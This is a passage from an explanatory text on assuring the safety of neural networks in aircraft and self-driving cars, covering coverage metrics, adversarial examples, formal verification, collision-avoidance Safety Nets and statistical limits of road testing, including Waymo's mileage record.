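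Under a simplified rule, an airliner's spoilers deploy if the pilot has armed them and either there is enough weight on the wheels or the wheels are turning fast enough. This decision has the form "A and (B or C)". Its three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels turning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
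| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can be enough.

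If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would have failed. Coverage also exposes code that no requirement explains, because tests based on the requirements will never run it. But it cannot expose a bad requirement. Test 3 matches the situation of the A320 at Warsaw, and the software would have passed, because its specification required the spoilers to stay in.

Coverage of the code that runs a network is easy to achieve and shows very little. In many networks, the fixed function in each unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The program implements this as one decision with one condition, and it uses the same few lines for every unit. A single photograph usually produces positive sums in some units and negative sums in others, so it can cover that decision completely. Everything the network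 has learned is in the weights, which the program treats as data.

*DeepXplore* (2017) demonstrates the problem on 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's code. The researchers measured line coverage, which is weaker than MC/DC, but MC/DC would add little for code with so few decisions.

### Neuron coverage

The same researchers proposed a substitute. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units, or neurons, that at least one test has activated, meaning that the unit's output exceeded a threshold t:

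neuron coverage = (units with output above t for at least one test) ÷ (all units)

With t = 0.75, the ten inputs that had covered all the code activated at most 34% of the units in any network, and only 0.3% to 1.5% in the networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories. The researchers argued that each unit tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so activating more units tests more of what the network has learned. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active units on average, while two images of different digits shared 46.

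Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage and evaluates a version of MC/DC for networks. Another measure takes the range of outputs each unit produced during training, divides it into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach.

The evidence that these coverage measures find faults is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares the coverage of many test sets with the number of faults each reveals, and concludes that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection". In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*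 (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated earlier experiments and confirmed that tests designed to raise coverage were less effective than tests that follow the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to cause an error. But they also found that retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had uncovered, so the two kinds of test may find different problems.

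*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a more favourable result, that tests covering more of a network's "critical pathways" fail significantly more often. Engineers can use this to locate a known fault, but not to decide when they have tested enough.

The analogy with code breaks down because a fault in a network seldom belongs to a single unit. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs, so an unexecuted line is a definite gap. But a network's answer depends on how thousands of units combine, so activating each unit once leaves nearly all the combinations untested. Full neuron coverage is also quick to achieve. DeepXplore, which generates tests automatically, reached it on three networks for steering a car in about 12 seconds or less, starting from 12 images. That result excludes one type of layer, whose units are hard to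 activate.

The more useful part of DeepXplore may be how it recognises errors. It gives the same input to several networks trained for the same task and looks for disagreements, so it needs no specification of the right answer. By making 2,000 road images lighter or darker, it found at least 1,720 disagreements for each of the steering networks. It misses any mistake that all the networks make.

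### Reading a network

Code review works because people can follow a program's logic. Salay and Czarnecki point out that it could work for a pedestrian detector even without a specification, since every reviewer is an expert on what pedestrians look like and would recognise bad logic. But reviewers would have to be able to read the logic, which is possible with only some kinds of machine learning. For example, a Bayesian network for weather forecasting may have parts called "temperature" and "precipitation type", and a meteorologist can judge whether the links between them make sense. A deep network usually has no such named parts.

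*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) explains why two standard methods of analyzing program code are hard to apply to a neural network. Engineers often check the intermediate values in a program, for example that a calculated distance is never negative. A neural network may have millions of intermediate values, and usually none of them stands for distance. Engineers also trace every path through a program. If each ReLU counts as a choice between on and off, a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, a number with 91 digits.

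Opacity makes a neural network awkward to assess and can also make it dangerous in use. Pavlitska and colleagues list it among the hazards of networks in self-driving cars, because developers who cannot debug a network may not discover its failure modes until the car is on the road. An attacker could also exploit opacity by causing errors that nobody can trace.

Interpretability researchers try to make networks understandable. Some methods describe a whole model, while others explain a single answer, for instance by marking the pixels that most influenced a detection. The marked pixels might show that the network was responding to a kerb instead of the person standing on it. This is useful to an engineer, but it covers only one image, and a reviewer would need to know what the network does with all the others.

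Another option is to design the network so that people can inspect it. Valentin considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image, and proposes training it so that separate internal values represent the sideways offset and the angle to the centre line. Engineers can then test whether exactly one internal value predicts each quantity. This works better for tasks with a few known physical quantities than for recognising pedestrians, where nobody has a full list of the relevant features.

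By late 2026, interpretability research had not made large networks reviewable the way code is. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) still describes the black-box nature of language models as a fundamental challenge for certification. It suggests automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines whose behaviour mathematicians understand well, as a possible route to firmer guarantees.

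### Adversarial examples

Even a network with excellent test results can fail on an image that looks the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method produces one in a single step. It calculates whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the network's error, and then moves every value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

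x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

Tiny changes to an image matter because they add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and a unit takes all of them as inputs, with weights of average size 0.01. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can shift the unit's sum by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, but an attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each value so that every change moves the sum in the same direction.

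Attacks also work in the physical world. Pavlitska and colleagues cite several demonstrations of printed patches fooling the perception systems of self-driving cars. In one threat they assess, a sticker on a vehicle makes a network detect an empty road, and they rate the risk as high.

The usual defence is to aim for pointwise robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of x:

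f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε

If distance means the largest change to any one value, and ε is 1/255, the network must give the same answer when any combination of values moves up or down by one step. Testing cannot establish this, because even a small image has too many such variations to try.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network f has a required property for every input in a chosen set. If X is the set and ψ is the property required of the output, the proof must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. Pointwise robustness is one such property. A verification program looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ, and the proof is complete once the program has shown that none exists.

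Most current programs calculate limits on what the network can output. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a small network without ReLUs calculates

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

The safety rule requires z to stay below 3. The quickest method handles one layer at a time. It calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so z lies between −4 and 4, which is too wide a range to confirm the rule. The rule does hold, because z equals 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. The quick method misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as if both could reach 2 at once. A more careful method, CROWN, expresses the limits in terms of the original inputs and gets the exact answer here.

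*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), which uses this example, describes both methods as sound but incomplete. In principle they never approve a false property, but they may fail to confirm a true one. When a complete method cannot tell whether a ReLU will be on or off, it splits the problem into two cases and examines each, splitting again if necessary. The number of cases can double with every uncertain ReLU. The 2017 work on Reluplex, an early verification program, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponential time in the worst case.

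An annual competition shows how far the programs have come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report its results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters (weights and constants) | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
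| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Networks that generate and judge road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The largest numbers may overstate what the programs can verify, because the programs did not necessarily solve every problem in the competition, and some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers, a type of network that many current AI systems use, had two or three layers because the problem's designers shrank them to make verification possible. Even a proof of robustness would not make these transformers good classifiers, since they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

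The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main part of the competition and found counterexamples to another 1,082. Counterexamples are useful to a developer as well as proofs, because each one is a specific input that needs attention. The verification programs are themselves software, and two other leading entries gave a few incorrect or incomplete answers. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of computer but not on another, because of differences in rounding. An assessor would therefore need to know that the proof applies to the hardware in the vehicle.

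Progress continued in 2026, but mostly on small networks. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between handling large networks and obtaining definite answers, and tests a faster method on two standard sets of tiny images. Vorobyov and Ilyushin try to reduce memory use, because verification often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. The weights alone of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units need about 4 GB. They divided the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on some wide networks, and they completed a proof for one of the competition's larger 100-category classifiers.

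Developers can prove robustness for much larger networks if they design the networks for it. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes a design, with up to billions of parameters, that limits how much the output can change when the input changes. If each score changes by at most L times the change in the input, and the winning score leads the next by m, no input change smaller than m/(2L) can reverse the result. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, for example, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse it. The calculation takes almost no time, but it covers only this kind of robustness, and developers cannot apply it to a network already trained without such a limit. For ordinary language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main verification methods as limited to small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible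 for models with billions of parameters.

### Is robustness the right property?

In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that the usual proofs of robustness provide little confidence in a self-driving car. Their objections have nothing to do with the size of the network, so faster computers would not resolve them.

One problem with such a proof is that ε, the limit on how much each value may change, is arbitrary and matches human sight poorly. Suppose the limit is 10 steps out of 255. Brightening a whole photograph by 11 steps exceeds it, although few people would notice the change. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues add in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) that images at exactly the same distance from an original can look very different. A larger ε that covers more harmless changes may therefore also cover images that should get a different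 answer.

A proof of robustness covers only particular images and slightly altered copies of them. Developers can prove that a detector is robust around each of 10,000 test photographs, but the car will see other images, which nobody can list beforehand. A robust detector can also be wrong, since it may miss the same pedestrian in a photograph and in every slightly altered copy.

The emphasis on invisible changes fits few real attacks. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Bloomfield and colleagues cite researchers who could not find a convincing case of an attacker needing the change to be imperceptible. The objection is weaker when robustness is meant to protect against accidents, because ordinary sensor noise also makes small changes. However, noise is very unlikely to produce the worst possible pattern of changes.

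Researchers have since tried to verify that networks can handle changes that matter on the road. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that limits on pixels cannot describe a change in the weather, and offers certificates for variations that people specify in words. One of the competition's benchmarks covers camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another tests a network that judges the distance to a vehicle. A second network generates the pictures from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and a verification program can check whether the first network judges the distance correctly throughout a range of those numbers. This is much closer to a real safety requirement, but the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can produce, and somebody has to show that they resemble what the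 car's camera will see.

Verification programs can also prove more general properties if someone can state them mathematically. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore considered the methods unsuitable for perception, but thought engineers could formulate useful properties for other parts of a self-driving car, such as planning.

### Collision avoidance

The most favourable case is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them how to avoid it. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to score each possible piece of advice in each situation. The scores are stored in a table, and the system recommends the advice with the highest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original table needs hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB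 (about 4.3 GB), while a recent flight management computer has about 0.5 GB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

These networks have only a few inputs, such as distance, angle and speed, and each has a physical meaning. An engineer can therefore write a property such as "never report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching". The developers of Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. But a network could have all ten properties and still disagree with the table in many situations.

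Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, aim for complete agreement with a method called a Safety Net. It accepts that the network will make mistakes and records them all:

1. Engineers train the network on every entry in the table, without keeping any back for testing, because the aim is to memorise a known list.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
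3. They store the correct advice for each entry that the network gets wrong in a smaller table of exceptions.
4. In flight, the system looks in the table of exceptions first, and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The method was tested on two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises pilots to turn left or right, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
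|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, and the engineers can establish this without understanding any of the network's weights. VCAS has about 36 million entries, and at the measured speed of 46 millionths of a second per answer, an ordinary processor could check them all in half an hour. Even a very bad network would be acceptable, since its errors would only make the table of exceptions longer.

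The saving in memory is much less certain. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, but their simplified tables are far smaller than the real ones. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 10,000 times as many entries for each network, and they warn against treating their totals as estimates for a certified product. Even for the simplified tables, a plain list of the advice for each entry would take less memory than the Safety Nets that replace it. Each piece of advice fits in one byte, so the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The researchers expect that storing the exceptions more compactly could reduce the total for VCAS to about 20 MiB, but more compact storage could shrink the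 plain list as well.

The guarantee also doesn't cover points between the table's entries. Real aircraft are rarely at exactly the distances and angles in the table, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest entry, while the original ACAS X design interpolates between several. An earlier Safety Net study from 2021 used formal verification to prove agreement over continuous regions instead of single points. It covered 304,000 regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time until the closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

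Both studies define correct advice as whatever the table gives. The quality of that advice depends on the model behind the table, including its assumptions about how pilots respond and how the other aircraft moves. If one of those assumptions is wrong, a Safety Net will reproduce the resulting bad advice exactly.

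## How much can testing and operating experience prove?

Christensen and colleagues could compare a collision avoidance network with its table at every entry. A network that reads camera images has no such table, and engineers can neither specify most of what it should do nor review how it does it. They can still run the system, count its failures and calculate what they can conclude from the count. For conventional software, this operating evidence supplements strong evidence from design and verification. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, expect self-driving cars to depend more heavily on operating evidence, because machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance.

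### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the result of one trial does not affect the others. A trial could be an hour of flight, a kilometre of driving or an encounter with a pedestrian. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1 − C chance of passing:

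(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

For small p, this gives n ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ p. At 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the test needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A flight control function that may fail at most once in a billion hours must be tested for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft flying continuously 342 years. A car maker whose target is one collision per 3.85 million km needs 2.996 × 3.85 million, or about 11.5 million km without a collision. Burton and colleagues, who use this example in a 2026 paper, give 11.6 million, which matches rounding the multiplier up to 3. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would cover the distance in about three months. Testing of this kind is therefore practical for the car's collision rate but not for the flight control function's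 failure rate.

The 95% means that a car with an unacceptable failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe, which would also depend on how likely the car was to be safe before anyone tested it.

### When the system fails during the test

A single failure during testing does not rule out a low failure rate, but it increases the amount of testing needed to demonstrate one. If a system fails m times on average in a test of a given length, the probability of seeing at most one failure is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). Setting this to 5% gives m = 4.74, compared with 3.00 for a test with no failures. The same method works for larger numbers of failures.

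| Failures in the test | Trials needed at 95% confidence | Distance for a target of one collision per 3.85 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 11.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 24.2 million km |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 29.9 million km |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against planning for 11.5 million km and then extending the test to 18.3 million if a collision happens. A car exactly at the unacceptable rate has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing only after the extension. The extension therefore lowers the confidence from 95% to about 92%, and each further extension lowers it again.

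Betschinske and colleagues also describe how the car industry sets a target. Their example comes from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance rather than by a fault. An automatic emergency brake may activate for no reason, and the car behind may hit the braking car. In the example, such collisions must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, add a safety factor, and convert the result into a test distance. For a self-driving car, the same method gives test distances that Betschinske and colleagues call infeasible.

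### The limit for highly critical software

This limit applied to critical software long before deep learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Engineers running ten copies continuously would expect to wait about 114,000 years for one failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

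Finding and fixing bugs does not get around the problem. In reliability growth modelling, engineers plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

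Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking how well past success predicts future success. Suppose that a system has run for t hours without failing, and that before the test every failure rate seemed equally plausible. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then only one half. Good evidence for the next billion hours would therefore take far more than a billion hours of experience, unless there were other grounds for trust. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top integrity level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

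Airliners have such other grounds for trust. Rushby argues that the work done under DO-178C makes it likely that their software has no critical fault at all. This argument is hard to apply to a perception network. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) divides a network's error into three parts. Better training can reduce one, and a better network design can reduce another. The third, the Bayes error, remains even for the best possible classifier, because the right answer for some inputs is uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently. If some failure rate always remains, the network will eventually fail, however carefully engineers built it.

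### Distribution shift and rare conditions

A failure rate belongs to a system in a particular environment. Zhao and colleagues define a network's error as a sum over all possible inputs x:

error rate = Σ (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × O(x)

Here O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x occurs in use. Distribution shift changes O(x) while the network stays the same. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 0.1% of the test encounters happen in fog, the measured rate is about 1.1 misses per 10,000. In a city where 10% of encounters happen in fog, the same detector misses about 11 per 10,000. Both measurements would be correct, but testers could not use the first to predict the miss rate in the foggy city unless they had recorded the weather.

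Conventional programs also fail at different rates in different places, as the A320's did on a wet runway. But engineers can read a program to see which inputs it treats alike, and a formula that works at 40 km/h usually works at 41. They have less reason to extend a neural network's results from tested inputs to others. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe neural networks as usually not robust on inputs they have not seen. They add that the operating domain can shift over time and produce conditions that nobody considered during design. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters became common will encounter more of them each year, even if it is used in only one city.

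Some failures need a specific trigger, such as an unusual vehicle or a reflection from a wet road, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. Each condition may be very rare, but there can be a great many of them. If 1,000 conditions would each cause a failure, and a car meets each one about once in 10 million miles, testers will have met about 632 of them after 10 million miles. Even if engineers fix all 632 without causing new problems, the remaining 368 will together still cause a failure about every 27,000 miles. The extreme case is Burton and Rueß's "black swans", conditions that are unknown or even unknowable beforehand.

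### Clustered errors and retraining

The rule of three requires independent trials, and a network's errors tend to come in groups. A camera recording 30 images a second might produce 3,000 images of the same person against the same wall in 100 seconds, which amount to little more than one trial. If the images were independent, 3,000 with no misses would be enough to show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Counting whole encounters instead of images removes most of this error. Encounters can be related too, because the same low sun may affect every one on a winter afternoon. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that such links between successive trials matter little when failures are absent or rare, but they call for more study.

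Accidents can also cluster across a whole fleet. Human drivers differ, so a confusing junction will mislead only some of them, whereas thousands of cars running the same network may all make the same mistake there. Even if the average accident rate were the same, the fleet's accidents would happen closer together, so a year with few accidents would be weaker evidence about the next.

Retraining creates a more basic problem, because the statistics apply to one fixed system and a retrained network is a different one. If it takes 11.5 million km to establish a collision rate and the company releases new software every 5 million, then strictly speaking no version is driven far enough to establish its rate. The population of human drivers also changes, but gradually, whereas a software release can change every car in the fleet at once.

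Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason why a company might still add up the distance driven by different versions. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, written as ordinary code, that brings it to a safe stop when something goes wrong. If this subsystem catches most of the network's mistakes, the car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the network changes. They call this a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching them. They also reject safety claims that extrapolate the falling rate of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. A falling rate helps a company plan development, but the data come from many versions of the software, and most disengagements are much less serious than a crash.

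### Waymo's 270 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need 400 years.

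At the time, no company was close. When Waymo, a self-driving company with the same parent as Google, had driven 5.6 million km, Paddock thought that even 16 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?*. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list discussion from December 2025, objected that nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before it knew how often they killed people.

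Waymo has since analysed its crash record over almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the result does not settle the question they asked. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

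Most importantly, Waymo's figure concerns injuries, while Kalra and Paddock's concerned deaths. Their American data include 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths. At those rates, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to about 208 injuries but only about three deaths. Two hundred injuries are enough to detect a large difference, so the distance can support a strong claim about injuries, but three deaths are too few to support one about deaths. Waymo's cars would have a 23% chance of covering the distance without a death if their death rate were half the human rate, and a 59% chance if it were 82% lower, so neither a death nor the absence of one would be surprising. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles. The human rate includes deaths in which someone else was to blame, so a fair count would have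 to include a death caused by a speeding driver who hit a stationary Waymo car.

A company could argue that deaths come from the same kinds of crash as injuries, only more violent ones, so a reduction in one implies a reduction in the other. This inference is reasonable for human drivers, but a machine might have a different pattern of crashes. For example, it might avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that distracted people cause but occasionally fail to detect an obstacle at high speed.

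The software also changed over those 270 million miles. Fortune reports that Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. If an average ride covered six miles, the fleet would need about 90 weeks to drive 275 million miles with one unchanged version. The long record is therefore good evidence that Waymo knows how to develop and operate such cars, but weaker evidence about the version released last month. Waymo's own safety case uses more than mileage.

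The miles also come from the places and conditions where Waymo chose to operate. The comparison with human drivers is meant to account for this, but it cannot provide evidence about roads where the cars have seldom driven. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the 270 million miles came from slower streets. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

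Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, so these events would not have changed its injury statistics. A large mileage total can hide rare conditions like these, since a car may drive millions of freeway miles without meeting police who are deliberately slowing traffic. Several cars made the same sort of mistake at one closure, which also shows how errors can cluster in a fleet. California did not need a statistically significant accident rate to act, because the behaviour itself was evidence that the cars had misunderstood the situation.

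### Starting from what engineers already know

Before road tests begin, engineers already have results from simulation, test tracks and checks on individual parts. Bayesian statistics can combine these with the road test results. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each possible failure rate seems before the road tests, and updates it with the results. When the tests produce few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and assessors often choose a shape that makes the mathematics easy. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a prior for convenience adds unjustified assumptions and can make a system look safer than it is.

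Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If a test of n miles has no failures, the worst case puts all of the confidence θ exactly at ε and all of the remaining doubt just above p, the highest acceptable rate. The confidence that the system meets p after the test is then at least

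θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is Kalra and Paddock's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance needed for 95% confidence depends on how sure the engineers were beforehand that they had achieved the rate they aimed for, which we assume is 100 times lower than p.

| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
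| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with good reasons for 90% confidence can cut the driving by three quarters, while a sceptical assessor needs more than the 275 million miles from the rule of three. The last row shows the danger of relying on initial confidence, because an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no road test, and the whole safety claim then rests on the reasons for that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, from verification of a simple safety subsystem, or from the proportion of similar systems that later proved free of safety faults. Deep learning offers little evidence of that last kind, because few comparable systems have long records.

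With 90% initial confidence, one death during the test also raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. This figure assumes that the lowest rate the assessor considers possible is one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the paper's illustrative value. The increase is so large because, under the worst-case prior, a car that met its goal would be so safe that a death was almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. An assessor who can justify a higher minimum rate would get a smaller increase.

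Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new software versions and new environments. The assessor states how the failure rates before and after the change are likely to be related, for example with 90% confidence that the new version is no worse. Miles driven before the change then still count as partial evidence. After retraining, someone must therefore defend a specific claim about how the failure rate changed, and the extension does not supply the evidence for it. Both the original method and the extension assume independent trials and a constant failure rate between changes.

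### Near misses and selected scenarios

Another way to need less data is to learn from events that almost became accidents. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river levels. For a car, they could record how hard it had to brake in each dangerous encounter, fit a curve to the most severe cases, and extend the curve to the point where braking would no longer prevent a collision. A common form of the curve gives the probability that a measurement exceeds a high threshold by more than y, once it has passed that threshold:

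(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The data determine σ, which sets the scale, and ξ, which sets how quickly extreme cases become rarer. In the simplest case, where ξ approaches zero, each equal increase in the braking threshold reduces the number of events above it by the same factor. Suppose a test fleet records 1,000 encounters that require braking harder than 6 m/s², 100 that require more than 7 and 10 that require more than 8. The curve then predicts one encounter above 9 in the same distance and one above 10 in ten times the distance, although neither occurred in testing.

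This method works if collisions are more severe versions of the near misses. In a river, for example, rain causes both ordinary high water and floods. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian it has detected may fit the same pattern. But if the car's network does not detect the pedestrian, the car will not brake, and earlier instances of increasingly hard braking will not have predicted the collision. The method therefore covers errors in judging distance and speed better than the missed detections that make deep learning hard to assess.

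Scenario testing checks whether a car can handle particular situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a method that uses data from human driving to establish how such situations normally unfold. The researchers spread the tests over ordinary and risky cases, judging difficulty partly by the braking required. If the car passes every test, they conclude with a stated confidence that it avoids a collision in a certain proportion of situations. By the rule of three, if the cases were a random sample, about 3,000 passes would support a claim of 99.9% at 95% confidence. This is far quicker than waiting for thousands of dangerous cut-ins on the road. However, the result covers only the scenarios included in the tests, so it would cover the police roadblock on the freeway only if somebody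 had thought to include it. If the tests take place in simulation, engineers also have to show that the simulated sensors make the same mistakes as real ones.

Betschinske and colleagues compared many such methods, including extreme value analysis, for driver assistance and self-driving systems. They found that every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. This negative result is more credible because the research was funded by a company in the Continental group, a large car parts supplier, which would have gained from a cheaper substitute for road testing.

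### Redundancy

Building a system with several independent parts reduces the amount of testing needed the most. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its simplified example has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian.

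Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues do not conclude that the first sensor never fails. They estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss, so if the sensors fail independently,

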